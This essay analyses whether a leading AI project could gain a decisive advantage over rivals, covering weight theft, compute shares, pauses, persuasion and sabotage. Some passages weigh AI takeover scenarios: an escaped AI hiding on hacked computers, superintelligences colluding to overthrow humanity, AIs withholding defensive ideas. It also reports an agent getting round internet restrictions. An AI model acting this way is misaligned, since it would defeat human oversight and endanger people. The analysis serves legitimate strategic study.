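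Kokotajlo also offered a toy model in which each project publishes or hoards its innovations, and can use its own hoard plus everything public. Suppose there are 1,000 public innovations, the leader has hoarded 100 more, and each of ten rivals has hoarded 60 different ones. The leader can use 1,100 innovations and each rival 1,060, even though the rivals have hoarded 600 in total. The leader can thus be ahead of every rival without inventing more than all of them combined. If having more innovations also speeds up discovery, the leader's hoard grows faster than any rival's.

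This works only if the leader keeps its secrets. Kokotajlo expected research to speed up enormously but leaks and successful spying to become only a little more frequent, since people and institutions would change slowly. England failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but it had to guard an entire economy for decades, whereas an AI company might need to guard its secrets for only a few years. In Kokotajlo's scenario, a one-year lead shrinks to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, though by his own multipliers it should be 5 to 50 years. Six months would match his thirty-year lead only if progress were at least sixty times as fast as it was then.

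Christiano's main objection was that companies sell access to their technology to fund further development, so a company that kept its technology to itself would have less income, buy less computing power and fall behind. A single project also could not easily have more computing power than all the others combined, because it would need a large share of the world's spending, and by then it would be more like a coalition of states. Kokotajlo replied that investors had funded loss-making AI companies for years, but conceded that in a booming economy such investors might soon be poor compared with those who had backed companies that sold their products. A government could avoid this problem by taxing the booming economy to pay for a secret project.

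Another participant, Wei Dai, suggested that a company could sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. The distillation campaigns show that this protects a language model less well, because its answers are good material for training other models. The campaigns are also evidence against Kokotajlo's expectation about leaks, at least for leaks through a model's answers, since MiniMax needed only a day to start copying a new model.

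None of these objections led Kokotajlo to withdraw the argument. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (Kokotajlo, 2021) explains a different mistake, which he found himself. He had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with one measured in time. If a leader is 600 ideas ahead and the follower gains 100 a month, the follower is six months behind. If public research then speeds up so much that the follower gains 1,000 a month, the same 600 ideas give a lead of only 18 days. To stay six months ahead, the leader would need a hoard of 6,000.

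A six-month lead at six times the old pace is worth three years of progress only if each project speeds up through its own AI. If the speed-up comes from published research, or from AI that anyone can rent, both projects get it at the same time and the lead shrinks to one month. The leader keeps its advantage in ideas, but the acceleration doesn't enlarge it. A commenter asked whether the power to dominate might depend on ideas instead of time, and Kokotajlo conceded that it might.

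The answer therefore depends mostly on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own secrets. In the review, Kokotajlo says that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage, but he gives no calculation for that figure. He and Christiano had also moved closer to agreement. Christiano agreed that a major world power might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily. Kokotajlo explained that he imagined a company gaining control of the US government, rather than fighting it, through lobbying and activism that its technology made more effective.

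### Theft with unequal compute

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others, shows how theft might work in a race between unequal projects. Its fictional Chinese company, DeepCent, starts about six months behind the American leader, OpenBrain, and China has only about 12% of the world's AI computing power. China assigns most of its AI researchers and chips to DeepCent. Early in 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2, a model that has roughly tripled the speed of OpenBrain's research.

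China remains behind after the theft because OpenBrain is already training better models and has about twice as much computing power as DeepCent. By autumn the gap is around two months. In one ending, the Americans keep racing because they think a two-month lead is too small to let them slow down for safety. In the other, the US government gives OpenBrain the computing power of its American competitors, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world total from about 20% to 50%. OpenBrain can then slow down to make its AI safer and still stay ahead.

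These numbers are the scenario's assumptions, not evidence that events would go this way. The logic agrees with the growth equation, though, because a stolen model moves the follower further along the curve, while the follower's chips determine how fast it moves from there. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that gave the United States about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14%, a ratio of about five to one. According to Anthropic, which supports export controls, distillation does not fully avoid this limit, because doing it on a large scale also requires advanced chips.

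### Leads that the leader gives up

A pause shrinks the leader's lead by whatever progress the follower makes in the meantime. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the company's reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), announced on 18 August, and a longer hold on its largest planned run, which OpenAI restarted on 28 August. Two weeks is about 8% of a six-month lead, and the loss was probably smaller because other work continued. A pause of the same length gives up more progress as research speeds up. If the pace doubles, two weeks of research produces what used to take a month.

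Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company stopped external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause, covering training and tool use by its most capable models, after an agent got round its internet restrictions. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards, so its pause has no end date and is harder to plan for than a two-week one.

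OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Holding back a finished model costs revenue, but it does not itself stop research, and the leader keeps what it has learned. An observer who counted the cancelled release as lost progress would underestimate OpenAI's lead.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on pace, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which by itself gives up little of a lead. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the call and promised to match that commitment. Two companies that slow down equally keep their positions relative to each other but lose ground to any rival that doesn't slow down.

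Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors. Under that policy, a lead gives a company time to work on safety, and leaks reduce that time before the company can use it. Kokotajlo's more recent work tries to avoid this problem. On a Lawfare podcast, he discussed *AI 2040*, a plan to delay superintelligence in which the United States and China are very open with each other about their AI research.

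### A worked example

Suppose a leader is six months ahead. The follower steals a model that saves it four months, and the leader then pauses for two months to fix a safety problem. If both projects would otherwise move at the same speed, they are now level (6 − 4 − 2 = 0).

In the next case, the follower has a quarter of the leader's computing power, and λ, the exponent for how strongly research speed depends on computing power, is 1/2. So the follower does research at half the leader's speed. The table shows the gap between them in months of the leader's work.

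| Moment | Gap at equal speed | Gap if the follower is half as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Before the theft | 6 | 6 |
| After the theft | 2 | 2 |
| After the two-month pause | 0 | 1 |
| Six months after work resumes | 0 | 4 |
| Ten months after work resumes | 0 | 6 |

The slower follower gains only one month during the pause and then falls behind by half a month every month. Ten months after the leader resumes work, the gap is as wide as it was before the theft and the pause. The usual mistake is to count what leaked and forget that a thief with less computing power then falls behind again.

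The table shows how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap, or time lead, is twice as long for a follower moving at half the leader's speed. That lead is two months when the pause ends and a year by the last row.

The order of events matters too. If the leader had paused before the theft, the theft would still have brought the follower to within two months of the leader, and the follower's own work during the pause would have gained it nothing. Repeated thefts would change the result more. If the follower stole an equally recent model every six months, the gap would grow from two months to five between thefts and drop back to two with each one.

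Rivals also take time to fall behind again. If the takeoff ends five months after the leader resumes work, the leader is only 3.5 months ahead at that point, and its lead returns to six months too late to matter.

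## Comparing the leader with all other AI combined

A project can be well ahead of its closest follower and still be weaker than everyone else combined. Rival companies, governments, banks and security software firms all have AI of their own. The leader therefore has to be stronger than all of them combined, or at least keep them from acting together.

### What the AI environment includes

Turchin and Denkenberger never define "environmental level of AI", but refer readers to a manuscript on self-improvement. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018), a later draft on the same subject, doesn't define it either. Turchin and Denkenberger's remarks on states show roughly what they mean. States are adopting AI and cyberweapons too, they argue, so the difference in power between them and a superintelligence may be fairly small, though people tend to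 imagine it facing "20th-century-style enemies".

Turchin also makes a stronger claim, that "the total population of AI will always outperform any single AI". The argument uses the equation n′ = n², where n is the number of agents and n′ is its growth rate. This is the growth equation with an exponent of 2, so the population reaches infinity on a finite date. A single AI that grows exponentially never reaches infinity, so the population must eventually overtake it.

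The population may overtake a single AI only very late. Suppose the population starts at 1 and is due to reach infinity after one year, while a single AI starts at 10 and doubles every month. The single AI stays ahead until about 13 minutes before the year ends. The equation also has a poor record as a forecast. Turchin cites a 1960 paper in *Science* that fitted a similar curve to human population, which reached infinity on 13 November 2026, but population growth began to slow in the late 1960s.

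The bigger problem is that the leader can run a million copies of its AI rather than a single agent. If populations grow faster because their members build on each other's ideas, the copies can build on each other's ideas too. The comparison is therefore between a population with one owner and a larger population split among many owners.

### The Hanson and Yudkowsky debate

The best-known argument about whether one project could outdo everyone else took place between Hanson and Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. They debated it again in person in June 2011.

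Hanson thinks ability comes mostly from a huge stock of tools, methods and knowledge that many people have built. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates his view with gears, which led to the steam engine, which led to the railway. Each invention gave other people something to build on. A project that keeps to itself has to recreate much of this stock, while its rivals can buy from one another. Hanson argued in the essay "Dreams of Autarky" that people who imagine future technologies too easily assume small groups will be self-sufficient, although economies have become more interdependent. He also thought the gains from farming and industry had spread more widely than those from earlier leaps, because people had become better at copying and trading.

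Yudkowsky argues that an AI could pull ahead because it can improve the thinking it uses to make improvements. The laboratory of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, built tools for intellectual work and used them to build better tools, but it didn't race ahead of everyone else. Hanson took this as evidence against runaway projects. Yudkowsky replied that the tools had left the researchers' brains unchanged, whereas an AI that redesigned its own thinking would have no such fixed part.

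Yudkowsky also pointed to human evolution, in which one species became much more intelligent and took over without trading its discoveries with the others. His essay "Total Nano Domination" considered a project that could use molecular machines to build almost anything from raw materials, and so would need much less from suppliers in the world economy. He also doubted that AIs with different designs could share much of what they had learned, whereas Hanson expected AIs that shared to beat those that didn't.

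Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky has changed his mind much. In a 2014 post, Hanson said he still saw no good reason to expect one small project to outgrow the world. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go without human games and, after three days, won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky saw this as evidence that a simple system could quickly surpass knowledge many people had accumulated. Hanson thought a single board game was weak evidence. Yudkowsky has since written that deep learning scaled and generalised faster and earlier than his 2008 arguments had suggested. Hanson was still defending his side in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate*, which its host intended as the authoritative follow-up.

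The evidence since 2008 is mixed. Yudkowsky was closer on generality, since one language model now does work that might have needed hundreds of specialised programs. Hanson looks closer on how much AI projects depend on outsiders and share with each other. Leading models learn from text that millions of people wrote, and they run on chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines. Distillation works between models with different designs, so skills pass from one AI to another. Several companies have also stayed within months of each other in capability.

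None of this rules out Yudkowsky's scenario, because the self-improvement loop he described is only starting. A leader with enough chips could improve its software for some time without buying anything. The disagreement is now about how far it could get on software alone before it needed more chips, experiments or ideas from outside.

### How large a capability ratio the leader needs

If AI labour equals compute multiplied by software efficiency, a leader with a share c of the world's AI compute matches all other AI combined when its software is (1 − c)/c times as efficient as theirs. With 20% of the compute, the leader needs software four times as efficient to match the other 80%.

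In the r = 2 case with a four-month lead, the ratio is 1 + 4/m when the leader is m months from its asymptote, so it reaches 4 when the leader is 1.3 months away.

| Leader's share of compute | Ratio needed | When it gets there (r = 2, four-month lead) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 3 hours before the asymptote |
| 10% | 9 | 15 days before |
| 20% | 4 | 1.3 months before |
| 30% | 2.3 | 3 months before |
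| 50% | 1 | From the start |

The 0.1% row might describe an AI that has escaped from its owners and is hiding on rented or hacked computers. Turchin guesses that a young AI could improve itself by a factor of 10 to 1,000 with fairly easy changes. Even a 1,000-fold improvement would only just make up for having so little compute, and only if nobody else had made the same changes.

If growth stops at a ceiling a week before the asymptote, a leader with 20% of the compute outweighs all other AI combined for a little over four months in total. This period ends when the followers get close enough to the same ceiling.

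If efficiency grows at a steady exponential rate, the leader must be two doublings ahead to be four times as efficient as its rivals. A six-month lead is enough only if efficiency doubles every three months. If efficiency triples every year, one of the estimates economists use, a six-month lead makes the leader about 1.7 times as efficient, and it needs 37% of the world's compute to match all other AI combined. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest of their estimates, the leader needs 24%.

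The Federal Reserve estimates that the United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power, so the country as a whole would outweigh the rest of the world even if its models were somewhat worse. But if five American companies held equal shares of that, each would have about 15% of the world total and need a ratio of nearly 6. China, with 14%, would need about the same ratio if it put all its chips into one project. 80,000 Hours more recently estimated that the United States has 16 times as much computing power as China. If the two countries still hold 88% of the total, China has about 5% and would need a ratio of 18.

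The answer depends heavily on whether the leader is a company or a country. When OpenBrain's share rises from 20% to 50% in *AI 2027*, the ratio it needs falls from 4 to 1, even if its software does not improve.

The calculation overstates the other projects' combined strength because it treats them all as four months behind, when many are further back. If a rival with 20% of the compute is four months behind and the remaining 60% runs software that is a year behind, then in the r = 2 case the leader matches everyone else combined 2.9 months before its asymptote, instead of 1.3 months.

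### When rivals don't work together

Rivals may not pool their work. Suppose a leader and four rivals each have 20% of the compute, and the leader has a capability ratio of 2. If one unit of AI labour is what a rival can do with 1% of the compute, the leader has 40 units and each rival has 20, for a combined 80. The leader is weaker than the group but twice as strong as any member. If the four rivals make the same discoveries separately, they may progress little faster than one of them would alone.

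Turchin and Denkenberger think many AIs might settle into two camps, by force or by alliance, much as American politics settled into two parties. That would help the weaker projects pool their labour, but only if they saw the danger in time and trusted each other enough to share their models.

The leader can also get more compute. As its AI improves, it can earn more from each chip and outbid its rivals for new ones. Raising its share of compute from 20% to a third would halve the ratio it needs, from 4 to 2. New chips take time to make, though, and a hostile government can block a sale.

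Seizing compute changes the balance faster. If the leader in the example takes over one rival's chips and runs its own software on them, it goes from half the strength of its combined rivals to 80 units of labour against their remaining 60. If the rival instead joins voluntarily and keeps its own software, each side has 60 units. The leader may therefore never need a ratio of 4 if it can deal with its rivals one at a time. However, the owners of seized chips can cut the power, and the other rivals may notice.

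### Quality against quantity

Multiplying compute by efficiency assumes that four mediocre researchers are as useful as one who is four times as good. Turchin suggests that this is often true, because a weaker intelligence can solve the same problem with more steps and more time. He accepts that it isn't true of every task. Chess is one of his examples of diminishing returns, since adding processors improves a program's play less and less.

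People have tested quantity against quality in chess too. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played a four-month game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves after reading advice from strong young players. Kasparov won but found the game very hard, and the crowd did much better than its average member would have.

CAISI found a twelvefold difference in odds between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which gives a rough estimate of how many extra attempts a weaker model needs to match a stronger one. If GPT-5.5 has a 50% chance of solving a task, DeepSeek's model has about 8%, and it would need nine independent attempts to have the same chance of at least one success. With 80% of the compute against GPT-5.5's 20%, it could make only four attempts for each one by GPT-5.5, giving it a 27% chance. On problems that both models usually fail, it would need about twelve attempts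 to match GPT-5.5.

Extra attempts help only if somebody can recognise the right answer and the attempts don't all fail for the same reason. A political strategy is harder to check than a proof or a piece of code, so a thousand weak proposals may be worth less than one good one. Turchin expects different AIs to fail in different ways and to find each other's errors, which would favour a varied environment. But companies train on similar data with similar methods, so their models may share many blind spots.

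### How defenders use AI

Some AI is already used for defence. Anthropic's partners use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in software, and the jump in disclosed vulnerabilities in June 2026 suggests that defenders are using such tools on a large scale.

AI can write some of the repairs as well. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a contest for automated security systems that ended in August 2025. In the final, the systems found 54 flaws in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. However, the organisers had planted these flaws, and installing a repair on millions of machines takes longer than writing it.

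Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws that the leader's newest AI could find. Defenders with an AI four months older find 900 of them and repair 90% of those. That leaves the leader 190 flaws, more than enough for a break-in. Such repairs make an attack harder and stop many weaker attackers, but against the leader they may matter less than measures that limit the damage from each break-in, such as keeping critical systems separate.

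Restricted access also makes defenders dependent on the leader. A bank that uses the leading company's best model for security is well protected against criminals, but much less protected against the company, which can withdraw the model, or against the model itself if it has goals of its own. Open-weight models avoid the first problem because nobody can withdraw them. AISI estimates that the best open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking, so a fully independent defender would be roughly that far behind.

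### Buterin's objection to AI 2027

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the leading AI in the scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He finds this inconsistent because the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. In one of its endings, the leading AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030 with biological weapons that spread unnoticed. Buterin says that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by then, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings.

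He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune defences another 1.5-fold. Together these would cut it 18-fold. He gives a range of 10 to 20, which he says would stop even measles. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so an 18-fold reduction would just about stop it, but a tenfold one would not.

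Buterin thinks defenders will eventually win in computer security as well. A powerful bug-finder will do a lot of damage at first if only the attacker has it, but once everyone has one, developers can find the flaws before they release their software. To counter persuasion, he wants people to have AI on their own devices that is loyal to them, so that a superintelligent persuader faces a person with an analyser only slightly weaker than the persuader. He thinks it might be enough for politicians, officials and other key decision-makers to have this. Defenders don't need a complete victory, because a high chance that an attack would partly fail could deter an AI that already had a lot to lose.

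His argument holds only if local security forces don't all depend on the leading AI, and if that AI can't disable every defence at once or control what everyone believes. He acknowledges that defence becomes unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead, so he wants the technology to spread widely enough to keep a balance of power. His objection means that anyone defending the scenario has to explain why nobody else keeps up, but it doesn't show that a large lead would be harmless.

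In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agrees that a rival with a trustworthy superintelligence could prepare for any particular attack. But he expects the leading companies to absorb, partner with or crush their competitors before then, and he thinks a defender six months behind would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. Even then, at least one of them would need an AI it could trust, and he expects the extra work of making it trustworthy to take more than three months.

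Tom Davidson replied that being six months behind seems fine, because large physical projects take years. If both sides need two years to build their equipment and work at a constant pace, a defender who starts six months late is three quarters finished when the leader is done. If each side's industry doubles every six months, the defender has half as much as the leader. Neither gap is hopeless for the defender, but if the attack is a week of hacking that needs no new equipment, a six-month lead could easily be decisive. Much of the disagreement depends on whether the decisive step is physical.

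Others in the discussion doubted that anyone would build the defences. Yudkowsky asked why nobody had already made an AI that could talk people out of delusions caused by AI. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, objected that AI would have to design the defensive technology, so if the best systems were all allied against people, they could produce poor versions of it. Davidson hoped that human experts would notice if an AI kept missing good ideas. Kokotajlo thought an AI could get away with withholding good ideas as long as experts disagreed about which ideas were good.

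The other AIs may also help the attacker. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, argued that several superintelligences with goals hostile to people could cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Davidson answered that one of them might prefer a deal with people and expose the others, and that human legal systems make people's promises to it more credible. Finnveden doubted that people would offer it enough. Adding up all the AI outside the leading project can therefore badly overstate the opposition in a contest between AI and humanity. The total is a better measure when the leader is a company or state and its rivals control their own systems.

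Kokotajlo conceded that the real outcome would probably be less clean than the scenario, perhaps "more like a messy war". He still expected humanity to be in a very bad position. A messy war is very different from a quiet defeat, so Buterin's objection has some force on this point even if the leader would win.

### Tomorrow's leader and today's world

A future leader's advantage depends on how much its rivals have also improved. The usual mistake is to compare it with the world as it is now. Turchin, for example, assumes 30 ways for an AI to improve itself, each doubling its power, for a total gain of 2³⁰, or about a billion. He concludes that an AI starting at human level would exceed the combined intelligence of humanity. That may be true if humanity has no AI of its own, but if rivals have already found 27 of the same 30 improvements, the leader is only 8 times as capable as they are with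 the same compute. If it had 10% of the world's compute, it would still be slightly weaker than the rest combined.

Defences take time to reach everyone after they are developed. Suppose the leader's AI learns a new kind of attack in month 0 and needs five months to prepare a large operation. In month 4, independent defenders get an AI that can find the same flaws, and their repairs take three months to reach most machines. The leader can therefore strike from month 5, two months before most machines are repaired. If defenders had been able to use the leader's model from month 0, most machines would have been repaired by month 3, but a leader planning the attack would have no reason to give them access.

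## Examining the means of defeat short of open force

A leader that is more powerful than its rivals still needs a way to stop them. It might buy them, outgrow them, persuade the people who control them, secretly sabotage their computers, or invent something they can't defend against. These methods require leads of very different sizes, and most look more promising against a company than against a state with nuclear weapons.

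### How large a lead is enough

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) suggests that an AI's ability to defeat its rivals may depend on how far ahead it is. The case for racing to build advanced AI usually assumes that AI becomes decisive at a particular level of capability, so that an AI at some level N could defeat everyone else, even a rival at level N − 1. The paper suggests that no single step may be large enough, and that an AI might need a wider lead, such as being at level 30 while its rivals are at level 15.

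Distance in levels is the time lead multiplied by the pace of progress. If the leader gains one level a month, it needs a 15-month lead to be 15 levels ahead. With a six-month lead, it would have to gain two and a half levels a month. The two views also imply different deadlines. If level 30 is a threshold, the leader has six months to act before a follower six months behind also crosses it. If distance matters instead, reaching level 30 doesn't help the follower when the leader is already at level 45.

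Each view may be right about a different kind of action. Breaking into a network takes enough skill to beat its defences, a threshold that rises as the defences improve. Beating a large army probably takes a wide margin. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a leader who pulls ahead by rushing through an intelligence explosion is more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no company or state has the advantage.

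Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks a much shorter lead could be enough. His essay series *Situational Awareness* uses the 1991 Gulf War as an example. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but an American-led coalition with a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that "a lead of mere months" might be enough after a rapid intelligence explosion.

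Aschenbrenner's figures support the claim about years better than the claim about months. He expects a century of military progress in less than a decade, a little over ten times the normal pace. At ten times, a lead of two to three years equals 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, about the lead the coalition had in the Gulf War, but a lead of six months equals only five years. For six months to match the coalition's lead, military technology would have to advance 40 to 60 times as fast as normal. The claim about months therefore needs an argument that doesn't rest on the Gulf War. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligences might win before anyone had deployed them widely, for example by hacking.

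The 1991 Gulf War is a poor guide to what a leader could do with new designs alone. The coalition had already built its weapons and trained people to use them, and it bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground war began. In *Victory Misplaced* (1996), the military scholar Stephen Biddle attributed the coalition's low losses to the combination of its technology and Iraqi mistakes. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to deter the coalition.

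Above all, the Gulf War was an open war. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call the belief in an easy and overwhelming victory the "dominance doctrine". They list advantages that its supporters cite, most of which are weapons, such as drone swarms, bioweapons and missile defences. These are reasons to think that a leader could win a war, but they offer little evidence about whether it could win without one.

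### Buying or absorbing rivals

A leader whose AI gets twice as much out of every chip can pay more for a rival than the rival is worth to anyone else. If a company would be worth $100 billion on its own and $200 billion in the leader's hands, any price in between leaves both sets of owners better off. The leader gets the chips and at least some of the staff, and the rival project ends without anyone breaking the law. Kokotajlo expects the leading companies to absorb their competitors in something like this way.

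Buying rivals could take longer than the lead lasts. Nvidia agreed to buy the chip designer Arm in September 2020 and gave up in February 2022, after regulators in several countries had objected. Those 17 months are almost three times as long as a six-month lead. A purchase also doesn't stop people from starting again elsewhere. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and OpenAI's founders set up their company the following year partly because they did not want Google to control advanced AI. Owners who believe the winner will take everything may refuse to sell for cash, although they might accept shares in the winner.

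Nobody can buy a government, and a government can forbid the sale of its companies, so the nearest equivalent to buying out a rival state is a settlement. Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's proposal that once the United States is clearly winning, it should offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would get a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs, and in return they would accept limits on the spread of superintelligence. To agree, China would have to believe that it had lost and trust the United States to keep the promise later, when China would have even less power to enforce it.

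### Outgrowing them

A leader might instead become so rich that its rivals could no longer compete. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, simulates this with two economies, a leader and a follower. The model tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI adoption, hardware and, in some versions, capital. The leader starts with an advantage that lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. After that, the outcome depends on feedback. Better AI leads to wider use, wider use produces data that improve the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Copying and market saturation counter this feedback by closing the gaps.

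Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, drawing the strength of most of these effects at random from wide ranges. The table shows how many ended with the leader's income at least 100 times the follower's by year 20. "Fast" and "slow" refer to how quickly each economy's capital adjusts.

| Head start | Hundredfold gap, fast capital | Hundredfold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
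| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

About half the runs reached a hundredfold gap, about a fifth converged, and the rest drifted apart more slowly. This does not mean economic dominance has a 50% chance, because the result depends mainly on how likely self-reinforcing progress is, which is an input to the model. One of the random inputs determines whether a lead in AI quality feeds its own growth. Sytsma draws it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so roughly 62% of runs have a positive value, which makes progress self-reinforcing. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive value. Roughly 78% of the runs with self-reinforcing progress reached the gap, compared with 5 or 6% of the others.

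The other runs show that a lead can grow without recursive self-improvement. Wider use can improve the AI, and better AI can widen its use. The lead grows if the product of the strengths of these two feedbacks is greater than the product of the rates at which the gaps in use and AI quality would close by themselves. If each feedback has a strength of 0.9 and each gap would close at a rate of 0.2 a year, the products are 0.81 and 0.04, so the lead grows. Only two runs reached a hundredfold gap this way, because a shortage of hardware soon limited the growth in use. Another 80 reached it because the leader kept spending its extra income on hardware.

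This route is slow. In a shorter article with the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median time to the hundredfold gap of about 10 years with self-reinforcing progress and 14.5 years without it, though a few runs took only three. Rivals could do a lot in that time, and the model leaves out alliances and other countries. It also assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and that people can rely on it. Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower restricts the leader's technology and hardware once the leader is five times as rich. Among runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap, the strongest restrictions prevented it in 93% of those without self-reinforcing progress but only 12% of those with it.

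A rich country also can't necessarily make a poor one obey. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that before nuclear weapons, a state as small as North Korea would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless it had another great power as an ally. The American economy is already roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, ten times the gap in Sytsma's definition, but the United States has not been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. A rival company is easier to defeat by outgrowing it, because a company that can't pay for chips has to stop training new models.

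### Persuading people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The AI moved them about 13 points further than a neutral chat did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics and researched them in advance. Ordinary people moved them 4.7. Of those who began by opposing the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

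The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. It might therefore have a smaller advantage in a spoken argument, or with an official who won't read long messages.

The study also compares AI with people, whereas the outcome of a race depends on how the leader's AI compares with its rivals'. The experiments used models from four companies, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024. If a two-year-old model can beat a champion debater, most rivals also have a model that can. They can use it to prepare their own arguments and to check the leader's.

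Winning over the public is also easier than winning over every person whose agreement the leader needs. Suppose five directors control a rival laboratory and all oppose closing it. If the AI has a 48% chance of changing each director's mind, independently of the others, it has a 46% chance of winning over a majority but only a 2.5% chance of winning over all five. Even these figures are too high, because directors have far more at stake than participants in an experiment.

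The leader may do better by persuading its own government, as in Kokotajlo's lobbying scenario. The government could then force other companies to give up their computing power, lawfully and without a war. This could eliminate domestic rivals but not foreign ones.

Fearon expects AI propaganda to produce distrust and division more than agreement. That might still help the side ahead in AI if it left a rival government unable to make decisions. He also admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort chosen officials, including those who control nuclear weapons. The persuasion experiments have not shown any ability close to this.

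### Covert sabotage and the example of Stuxnet

The best-known case of secret sabotage by software is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Whatever its legal status, it did not start a war, so it is a useful test of how much a quiet attack can achieve.

Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, noted that Iran had replaced about 1,000 uranium-enriching centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Its centrifuges often broke, but not usually in such numbers. Inspectors had counted 8,692 in November 2009, according to the Christian Science Monitor, so the loss was about one in nine. Iran also shut down many others for months. In February 2011, Albright and his co-authors concluded that the Stuxnet attack had slowed the plant's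 expansion but had not delayed the growth of Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium (Dawn, *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on*, 2011). By October 2011, according to figures from the Institute for Science and International Security (2011), the plant was getting about as much enriched uranium from each unit of raw material as it had just before the attack.

Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme differ widely. In January 2011, some press reports credited cyberattacks with a long delay because officials now thought Iran needed three to five years to build a weapon, up from a year or less in earlier estimates. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (2011) dismissed this as "just a pleasant self-deception". Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, found the evidence of damage "circumstantial and inconclusive" and thought the attack might even have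 helped Iran. She reasoned, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, that Iran protected its plants better afterwards and that other countries relaxed because they believed the programme was in trouble. The Christian Science Monitor's opinion piece *The troubling Stuxnet effect* argues instead that the worm held Iran back long enough for diplomats to reach the 2015 nuclear deal.

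The attack seems to have set Iran's nuclear programme back by months rather than years. The programme clearly recovered, with Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium growing from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute. The dispute over the length of the delay may never end, because nobody can observe how fast Iran would have gone without the attack.

A similar loss would hardly slow an AI laboratory. If research speed depends on the square root of computing power, a laboratory that lost one chip in nine for a year would work about 6% more slowly and lose about three weeks of progress. If speed is proportional to computing power, it would lose almost six weeks. Sabotage that secretly spoiled results could cause a much longer delay, because a laboratory that discovered that three months of its work was worthless would lose all three months.

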